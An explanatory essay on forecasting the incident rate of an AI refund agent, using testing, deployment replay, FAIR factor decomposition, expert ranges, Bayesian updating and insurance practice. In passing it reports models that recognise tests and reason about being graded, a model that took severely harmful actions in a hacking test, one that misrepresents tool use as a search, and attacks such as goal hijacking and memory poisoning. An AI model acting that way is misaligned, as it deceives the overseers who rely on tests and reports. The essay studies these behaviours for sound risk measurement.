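All of these methods depend on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, yet it says those tests did not reveal the misalignment behind its 2026 incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. In terms of the reweighting formula, this kind of task was missing from the table, so it added nothing to the predicted rate.

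Anthropic has since added the missing test, a capture-the-flag exercise in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. But the company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in use. If they arise in one run in 1,000, the model would do something severely harmful in about one run in 1,200, or about one in 1.2 million if they arise in one run in a million.

Tests can also miss a difference between two versions of a model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model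 unusually misaligned.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act differently during one. But in two groups of alignment tests, between 62% and 76% of the records contained reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

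A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, so the measured rate can be too low or too high. Anthropic's models did severe harm only when they thought something about the situation was fake, so an unconvincing test could make them look worse than they are. A tester who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't correct the measured rate.

Grading adds errors, and false alarms matter most when incidents are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and an automated grader catches 80% of incidents but wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000. In 30,000 runs, it will flag about 2 real incidents and 30 clean runs, which makes the rate look more than ten times too high. Someone can read 32 flagged runs in a day or two, so the retailer should always have them checked rather than use the raw count. Estimating how many incidents the grader missed is harder and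 requires planting known incidents to see what share it catches.

The grader's definition of failure also affects comparisons between models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the ratio between models' failure rates changed with the definition, partly because the broader definitions included gibberish. An insurer that compared two agents on a score that uses a broad definition might be ranking them by how often they produce gibberish.

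### Comparing predicted with observed rates

A developer can make a test more realistic by replaying real work. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the newer model's release, the same grader checked that model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare the predicted rates with the observed ones.

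OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) provides the most direct evidence available on whether tests predict behaviour in use. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical prediction for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies would have been about 7 or 15. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

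The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replaying was no more accurate than this on average for GPT-5.4, the only model whose observed rates the researchers hadn't seen when they fixed their predictions. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by at least half but only 3 of the 9 whose rate stayed fairly stable. The old rate is therefore a good forecast when rates change little, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will change.

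The largest error was for a habit that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, a factor of 21. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the large errors remained, so differences between the simulated and real systems had caused them, not changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is a strong reason to take the first step of the procedure seriously, since a small mismatch in the configuration can matter more than an outdated set of requests.

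The same grader measured both rates, so any kind of misbehaviour it consistently missed would be missing from both, and the prediction would still look accurate. The study covered chat replies rather than long agent runs, and it left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things. A replayed agent can't be allowed to delete a real file, and a website it visited last month may look different now. Williams and colleagues addressed this using about 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. When the simulation was run without the extra information, that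 model failed to tell them apart 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in these simulations were also similar to its real ones. Because the model was replaying its own work, this shows that the simulated tools were realistic but doesn't yet show that the method can forecast a new agent's behaviour.

The retailer could replay its 60,000 pilot conversations with the new model and no approver, which would remove both known differences between the pilot and production. If the agent paid no large wrongful refund, the upper bound would again be 30 incidents a year, but now for the configuration used in production. The customers' messages would still be replies to the old model, though, and a customer whose refund the new model refuses might argue in ways the log doesn't contain.

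Replaying can't measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends also using adversarial tests. An insurer or auditor without access to private logs can use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but no similar check exists for customer-service agents.

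The last safeguard is to release the agent in stages, which limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. The retailer could let it pay 5% of refunds without approval for a month, or about 2,500 runs. If the predicted rate of one incident in 33,000 runs is right, the chance of an incident in that month is 7%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one is 92%. The retailer should then expect two or three incidents, instead of the 50 that a full release would cause.

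A clean first month therefore rules out a disastrous rate but can't confirm the predicted one. Jones and colleagues suggest learning more from the same runs by continuing to measure how close the riskiest requests come to causing a failure. The retailer could rerun each week's most suspicious requests in the copied system and check whether their failure rates are rising faster than the forecast line. Neither method will reveal much about fraudsters who haven't yet noticed that the approver is gone.

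## Combining the evidence into a range and keeping it current

None of the evidence so far gives the retailer's risk manager a rate she can use directly, but most of it helps estimate part of the rate. The log shows what customers ask for, a test shows how the agent responds to a dangerous request, and planted cases show how many wrongful refunds get past the checks. Decomposition means estimating such parts separately and multiplying them.

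Security teams already do this with a method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, which defines FAIR's terms, splits the frequency of losses in two:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

A threat event is any act that could cause a loss, and vulnerability is the probability that it does. "Threat" covers errors and failures as well as attacks. In the standard's example, a technician who trips over a power cord has caused a threat event, which becomes a loss only if the cord comes out. FAIR can therefore cover an honest customer's request that the agent misreads, as well as a fraudster's request.

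### How far to split the rate

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* advises analysts to estimate the loss frequency directly if they can, and to split it into components when they have no record of losses, when controls have changed, or when they know more about the threats than about the losses. All three conditions apply to the retailer, which has no losses on record under the production configuration, is removing the approver, and has a log of 60,000 conversations.

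A useful split for the refund agent is

incidents a year = runs × chance of a hazardous trigger × chance of a harmful action, given the trigger × chance that the controls miss it

A hazardous trigger is a request, such as one with a forged receipt, that could lead to a large wrongful refund. The harmful action is the agent's attempt to pay that refund. The controls are the refund system's automatic checks, such as software that holds suspicious payments.

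Splitting a risk estimate into more factors does not always improve it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the non-profit SaferAI builds models this way for cyberattacks that use AI. They find that smaller factors are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but that each split leaves out some routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also each imagine a different route, in which case the product of their estimates describes no real situation.

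Murray and colleagues also warn against counting one failure twice, which is easy to do with agents. If the retailer tests the agent with the refund checks switched on and counts only the payments that go through, the result already reflects the checks. Multiplying it by the chance that the checks fail would make the agent look several times safer than it is.

The Open Group recommends a separate analysis for each kind of loss, so this calculation covers only wrongful refunds. Disclosures of customer data need their own triggers and controls, and the risk manager can add the two rates at the end.

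### Which factors can borrow a rate

Some of the ways an agent can cause harm were security problems before agents existed. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026) gives two examples. An attacker who steals an agent's password behaves much like one who steals an employee's, and a malicious software package can reach an agent the same way it reaches any other program. Conventional security data covers both, so an analyst can start from an established rate and adjust it.

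Kovrr argues that no existing rate can be applied to other failures, including goal hijacking (an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do), memory poisoning (an attacker plants false information in the agent's stored notes), and unplanned coordination between agents. The evidence for these failures is a handful of demonstrations and incidents, which supports a range at most. Kovrr sells risk estimates for agents, so its warning about confident figures goes somewhat against its interest.

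| Factor | Best available evidence for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Theft of the agent's password | Borrowed: past thefts from similar accounts |
| Compromised software package | Borrowed: records of past package attacks |
| Frequency of hazardous requests | Counted: the log |
| Harmful action, given such a request | Tested: hazardous requests in a copy of the refund system |
| Controls miss the action | Tested: planted wrongful payments |
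| Fraudsters' response to the approver's removal | Judged: the fraud team's experience |

A borrowed rate can at least show which routes deserve little attention. Suppose the retailer has had four password thefts in 2,000 account-years of running similar automated accounts, or 0.002 per account per year. Even if the agent's account attracts ten times as many thefts, this route adds only 0.02 incidents a year.

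Incident rates taken from public sources need to be corrected for unreported incidents. Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate* cites the UK's 2025/2026 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, in which only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one outside their own organisation. At that reporting rate, an estimate based only on external reports could be too low by a factor of 2.5, and by more if some attacks went unnoticed.

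### Asking for judgement as a range

For the remaining factors, the risk manager has to ask people for estimates. The Open Group recommends asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. It suggests starting with absurd limits, which counteracts the habit of staying too close to a first guess. Someone estimating the wingspan of a Boeing 787 could begin with 10 feet, the height of a basketball hoop, and 300 feet, the length of a football field, then move each limit inwards until it stops being absurd.

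The estimator then imagines two ways to win $1,000. One pays if the true value lies inside the range, and the other pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

When several people estimate the same factor, Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate):

1. Each expert makes an estimate alone.
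2. The group discusses the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert revises the estimate.
4. The analysts combine the revised estimates.

For each estimate, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The analyst uses that confidence to convert every expert's range to the same confidence level. For example, if an engineer is 80% sure that the controls miss between 10% and 40% of harmful actions, the equivalent 90% range is about 8% to 49%, assuming the uncertainty has the lognormal shape described below.

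The full procedure took SaferAI's experts up to a month of part-time work for one model, partly because a model could have tens of factors. The retailer has only three factors, so it could finish in an afternoon.

Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists. Its answers were consistent, and estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Its trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two human groups. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake. The retailer could use a language model to suggest triggers that the staff have overlooked, but shouldn't treat its answers as coming from additional independent experts.

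### Checking the judges

A 90% range is useful only if the people who give such ranges include the true value about 90% of the time. Cooke's classical model tests this by asking experts for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles on questions whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't, as *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* describes. Analysts score each expert on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true answers fit the stated percentiles. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on the World Health Organization's use of the method, explains that analysts also score how informative the ranges are, so nobody gets a high weight just by giving very wide ranges.

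In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions before estimating patients' chances of dying within 30 days. Only two, both surgical residents, were well calibrated, and together they received 93% of the weight. The weighting lowered the estimated risks from 21–63%, depending on the patient, to 12–51%. Relying almost entirely on two people is a drawback when the test has only 14 questions.

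The retailer can write ten such questions from its own records, such as how many refunds above £1,000 it paid last March. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain six or fewer of the ten answers only about 1% of the time. Anyone who scores that low should widen their ranges before estimating anything about the agent.

Reviewers need checking too. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, with the reasons for each, after altering three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who spots only 37% of errors could still catch all three, and crude errors are easier to spot than subtle ones.

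### The retailer's estimate

Suppose the risk manager has not yet run a large test. She estimates the following 90% ranges from a sample of the log, a few trials and her colleagues' judgement. The ranges are illustrative and assume that the newer model makes large mistakes less often than the pilot's model did.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous trigger, per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,160 | 1 in 1,000 |
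| Harmful action, given the trigger | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Controls miss it | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Incidents in 600,000 runs | 0.03 | 0.67 | 15 |

Multiplying the extremes gives 0.03 to 15 incidents a year. This range is too wide if the factors are independent, because the rate would be near an extreme only if all three were near the same end of their ranges.

To combine the ranges properly, she needs a distribution for each factor. The lognormal is a convenient choice for quantities that multiply. Its logarithm follows the normal bell curve, so the factors' logarithms can simply be added. The middle of each range is the square root of low × high, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is

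σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. This gives 0.70 for the trigger, 0.70 for the harmful action and 0.49 for the controls. For independent factors the variances add:

σ² = 0.70² + 0.70² + 0.49² = 1.22, so σ = 1.10

The median is the product of the middle values, or about 0.67 incidents a year. The 90% range runs from 0.67 ÷ e^(1.645 × 1.10) to 0.67 × e^(1.645 × 1.10), or from about 0.1 to 4. The mean is 0.67 × e^(1.22/2), or about 1.2, which is higher than the median because the estimate includes a small chance of very high incident rates.

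FAIR analysts usually get such results by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. Murray and colleagues draw probabilities from a beta distribution, whose values can't exceed 100%. Here, the lognormal would put the controls' failure rate above 100% in only about one draw in 900.

The range of 0.1 to 4 is for the underlying rate, and the number of incidents in any one year will also vary by chance. If incidents are independent, the retailer has about a 52% chance of at least one in the first year and a 6% chance of five or more. An insurer would start from the mean of 1.2 incidents, while the risk manager might set aside money for five.

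### What to measure first

The trigger and the harmful action each contribute 40% of the variance, and the controls contribute 20%. Even if the risk manager knew the controls' failure rate exactly, the range would shrink only to about 0.13–3.4 incidents a year.

The trigger is the best factor to measure first, because the retailer already has the data. At the middle value, the 60,000 pilot conversations should contain about 19 hazardous requests. If the risk manager searches them and finds 19, the 90% range for that number is about 12 to 28, so the trigger would be uncertain by a factor of 2.2 instead of 10. The overall range would narrow to about 0.16–2.9. To learn as much about the harmful action, she would need to see about 19 failures, which would take tests of about 1,200 different hazardous requests.

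The pilot's count can't include fraudsters the approver deterred, so she should keep counting in production. At the middle value, the agent would meet about 16 hazardous requests a month, and she would see a rise within weeks.

### When the factors move together

The Open Group's standards assume that the factors are independent, but for the retailer they may not be. If fraudsters find a trick that works on the agent, more of them will try it, so a higher chance of a harmful action would come with more triggers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out the fact that more attackers will try when success is more likely.

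*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests linking variables with copulas, which are functions that model the dependence between variables while leaving each one's distribution unchanged. If the factors are lognormal, the simplest version is a correlation between their logarithms.

| Correlation between each pair of factors | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
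| 0 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.1–4 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.05–8.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.03–15 |

The bottom row matches the range from multiplying the extremes, so that range is correct only if the factors are perfectly correlated. Even a moderate correlation nearly doubles the mean. The risk manager has no data to estimate the correlation, so she should report the results for correlations of both 0 and 0.5.

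### Updating with the agent's own record

Once the agent is live, its record can correct the estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Bayesian statistics, which treat expert judgement as a starting belief (the prior) and revise it as data arrive. For a count of incidents, the easiest prior is a gamma distribution, because the revised belief is then also a gamma distribution:

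new mean = (a + incidents) ÷ (b + years)

Here a is the shape parameter and b is the rate parameter. To match the retailer's mean of 1.2 and variance of 3.6, a must be 0.42 and b 0.34. The expert judgement in the prior therefore counts for as much as watching the agent for 0.34 years, or about four months, and seeing 0.42 incidents, so real data will soon outweigh it. The weighting is the same as in the actuaries' credibility formula, with the prior in place of the class average.

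If the retailer then replaces the model, it can discount the old record by multiplying both the number of incidents and the time by the same fraction. Statisticians call this method a power prior.

| First three months | Mean if the record counts in full | Mean if it counts for a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 0.7 a year | 1.1 a year |
| One incident | 2.4 a year | 1.6 a year |
| Two incidents | 4.1 a year | 2.1 a year |

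Discounting a record reduces the weight of bad results as well as good ones. A company that uses a small fraction after a bad quarter and a large one after a good quarter can steer the estimate towards the answer it wants, so it should choose the fraction before looking at the record. No formula gives the right fraction, and the one-fifth used here is a judgement.

A first quarter with no recorded incidents is weak evidence of a low rate, because the original estimate already gave it a chance of nearly 80%. If the retailer notices only half of its incidents, the three months count as one and a half months of observation, and the mean falls to 0.9 instead of 0.7. The gamma distribution also puts more weight on very low rates than the lognormal does. Updating the lognormal directly, which requires a computer, gives a mean of 0.8 after a quarter with no recorded incidents.

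The retailer can discount its earlier evidence more carefully by treating each factor separately. A new model doesn't change what customers ask for, so the count of hazardous requests can keep its full weight while the retailer runs new tests to estimate the chance of a harmful action.

### Near misses as an earlier signal

At the middle values, the controls stop about 78% of harmful actions, so the retailer should see between three and four near misses for every incident. Counting near misses gives an earlier warning than waiting for losses.

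The pilot's three near misses fit poorly with the retailer's estimate. They amount to one in 20,000 runs, the top of the range implied by the first two factors (1 in 1,000 × 5%). The middle values predict only 0.3 near misses for the pilot.

The newer model may be that much better, or the judges may have been too optimistic. If the risk manager updates the first two factors with these near misses and then applies the controls, the mean rises from 1.2 incidents a year to about 4. If she gives the near misses a fifth of the weight because they came from an older model, the mean rises to about 2. The assumption that the new model is better therefore matters more than any other in the estimate, and she should test it before launch.

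Near misses can fall because the controls have weakened. Suppose the agent attempts ten wrongful refunds in a quarter and the controls catch nine, leaving nine near misses and one incident. If the controls catch only five of the next ten, near misses fall from nine to five while incidents rise from one to five. The number of near misses can also rise because staff have started looking harder. The retailer can tell these cases apart by regularly planting wrongful payments and recording what share the controls stop.

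Near misses are also a biased sample of harmful actions, because they include only those that the controls can recognise. For example, a new type of fraud that passes every check produces no near misses.

### How cyber insurers managed without claims data

Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance developed before extensive claims data existed, and that insurance for AI agents will probably develop similarly. Cyber insurers measured each customer's exposure, used scenarios to set prices, limited how much they could lose at once, and passed part of the risk to reinsurers.

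Zhu proposes a minimum framework for agents with five layers of evidence:

1. An inventory of exposure, including the agent's transactions, autonomy and permissions.
2. An assessment of its controls, such as approval steps and the ability to undo actions.
3. A library of loss scenarios.
4. Loss sizes taken from similar claims in other kinds of insurance.
5. A map of the models, cloud services and other suppliers that customers share.

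Under this approach, the premium depends mainly on what an agent is allowed to do. Two retailers with equal revenue could pay very different premiums if only one lets its agent issue refunds.

Limits on accumulated loss are especially useful because an insurer can set them without knowing whether a fault that hits many customers at once happens every five years or every fifty. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployments for up to £250,000 each, and a third of them use the same model provider. A fault that hit all of those could cost £83 million. If the insurer can afford to lose only £50 million in one event, it can cut each policy's limit to £150,000, turn some customers away, or buy reinsurance for the other £33 million.

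Reinsurance also protects an insurer that has set the wrong price. In a quota-share contract, a reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the losses, so it shares the cost if the insurer has underestimated the rate. Zhu expects early agent insurance to rely on such contracts.

The retailer can set its own limits on losses. Kovrr suggests multiplying the time it takes to notice a problem by the agent's speed. The refund agent makes about 68 runs an hour, so a fault that goes unnoticed for four hours can affect at most about 270 runs. If each paid a wrongful refund of £1,500, the loss would be about £400,000. A rule that stops all refunds after £20,000 in an hour would cut the maximum loss over the four hours to £80,000, however likely the fault is. The rule also covers the batches of incidents that the 0.1–4 range leaves out.

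The cyber precedent shows that a market can operate while its rates are poorly known, but not that its early prices were right. Zhu offers no loss rate for agents and considers the lack of standardised loss data the most important limitation. He recommends that insurers record AI-specific causes for claims from the start, because evidence about agents will otherwise be lost among general cyber claims. The retailer should likewise record what triggered each incident or near miss, what the agent did and which control failed.

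### Scoring the forecast

Resilience, a cyber-insurance company, points out that a forecast of a rare event is hard to prove wrong. If the event happens, the forecaster can say that the forecast always allowed for it as an unlikely outcome. The remedy is to check many forecasts together. Among organisations that a model gives a 10% chance of a loss in the coming year, about one in ten should have one. If the model is calibrated and losses are independent, the number of losses among 100 such organisations would fall between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. Shared suppliers would make losses less independent and widen that range.

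An insurer can run this test, but the retailer has only one agent. The retailer forecast a 52% chance of at least one incident in the first year, so either outcome would be unsurprising. It can instead score its forecasts of the individual factors, which produce data much faster. For example, its range for the trigger implies 5 to 50 hazardous requests a month. If it counts 120 in the first month, it knows that the estimate is wrong, even if none of them caused a loss.

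The choice of score matters when events are rare, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.980 and 0.998, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives them 4.6 and 6.9. Even so, it takes hundreds of forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart. In 300 cases, the chance of at least one event is 95% if the true rate is 1% and 26% if it is 0.1%.

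### When to make a new estimate

Kovrr recommends rerunning an estimate when the agent changes instead of at fixed intervals, because the agent can gain a new tool or permission at any time. If the estimate is built from separate factors, a change rarely requires redoing all of it.

| Change | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Harmful action, given a trigger |
| New tool, wider permission, or access to another agent | The list of scenarios, then every factor affected |
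| Changed refund checks or monitoring | Controls |
| New customers, new products or a new fraud technique | Trigger |
| More runs | Only the multiplication, if the mix of requests stays the same |
| Incident elsewhere in a component the agent uses | Any factor that depends on that component |

An agent's access to other agents is easy to overlook. Kovrr notes that an agent with three narrow tools effectively gains broad database access if it can call a second agent that has that access. The risk manager should take the list of permissions from the systems that grant them, because the description written at launch may be months out of date.

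Some changes come without notice, such as a new fraud technique or a supplier's change to its service, so every estimate also needs an expiry date. For the retailer, three months would be reasonable, with an earlier review if hazardous requests or near misses fall outside their predicted range.

### Are these ranges only dressed-up guesses?

A sceptic could object that the calculation's three inputs are guesses, so its result is also a guess, even if it looks scientific. Experience in banking gives this objection some support. Dutta and Babbel (2010), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, judged that banks' use of scenarios to decide how much money to set aside for operational losses had been "arbitrary and often inaccurate".

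A published example for agents has similar problems. FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* considers an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day and makes an error in 0.5% of scans. That is 2.5 errors a day, but the article uses 2.5 a week and calculates an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million. Correcting the mistake multiplies the loss by seven. The article also gives no evidence for the 0.5%, and it treats every malformed email as a legal incident costing at least $50,000, although suppliers might ignore most of them.

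The example also partly answers the objection. Anyone can find the slip because the article shows its factors, and a bare statement that the agent carries "high risk" would have hidden it. The retailer also has to guess in any case. An executive who approves the agent because its pilot had no incidents is guessing that the rate is low, without writing down a number that anyone could check.

A guess split into parts is also easier to replace with evidence. A count can replace the guess about the trigger within weeks, and a test result can replace the guess about the harmful action. Dutta and Babbel proposed combining scenarios with historical losses rather than abandoning scenarios.

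A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If the retailer can tolerate ten incidents a year, the chance that the true rate is higher is under 1%, or 4% if the factors have a correlation of 0.5, so it could launch based on frequency alone. If it can tolerate only one, the chance that the true rate is higher is 36%, and it should strengthen the controls or measure more before launch.

The objection does hold for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The calculation has no factor for them, so the 90% range doesn't cover them, and more decimal places or simulation runs won't change that. Limiting the total loss protects against such scenarios better than refining the estimate does.

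### What a reported figure should state

The Open Group requires analysts to document their main assumptions and the source of each estimate, and it warns against results more precise than the inputs. For an agent, a reader needs at least the following:

- the event, with its threshold and how the count treats batches
- the number of runs and the period
- the configuration and the date
- the mean and the range, and whether the range describes the rate or the number of incidents
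- the source of each factor: counted, borrowed, tested or judged
- the assumed detection probability and dependence between factors
- the scenarios left out
- the expiry date and the changes that would end the estimate sooner

The retailer's statement could fit in one paragraph:

> The forecast is 1.2 wrongful refunds above £1,000, each counted separately, in the next 600,000 runs. The 90% range for the yearly rate is 0.1 to 4, and the chance of at least one is 52%. The forecast applies to the configuration approved for launch. All three factors behind it are partly judgement, and none comes from a large test. It assumes that the factors are independent; a correlation of 0.5 would raise the mean to 2.2 and the top of the range to 8.5. It also assumes that the new model makes fewer large errors than the pilot's; counting the pilot's three near misses in full would raise the mean to about 4.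 The forecast includes incidents that the retailer may fail to notice, but excludes data disclosures, stolen passwords and faults that affect many runs at once. It expires after three months, or when the model, instructions, tools, permissions or refund checks change.
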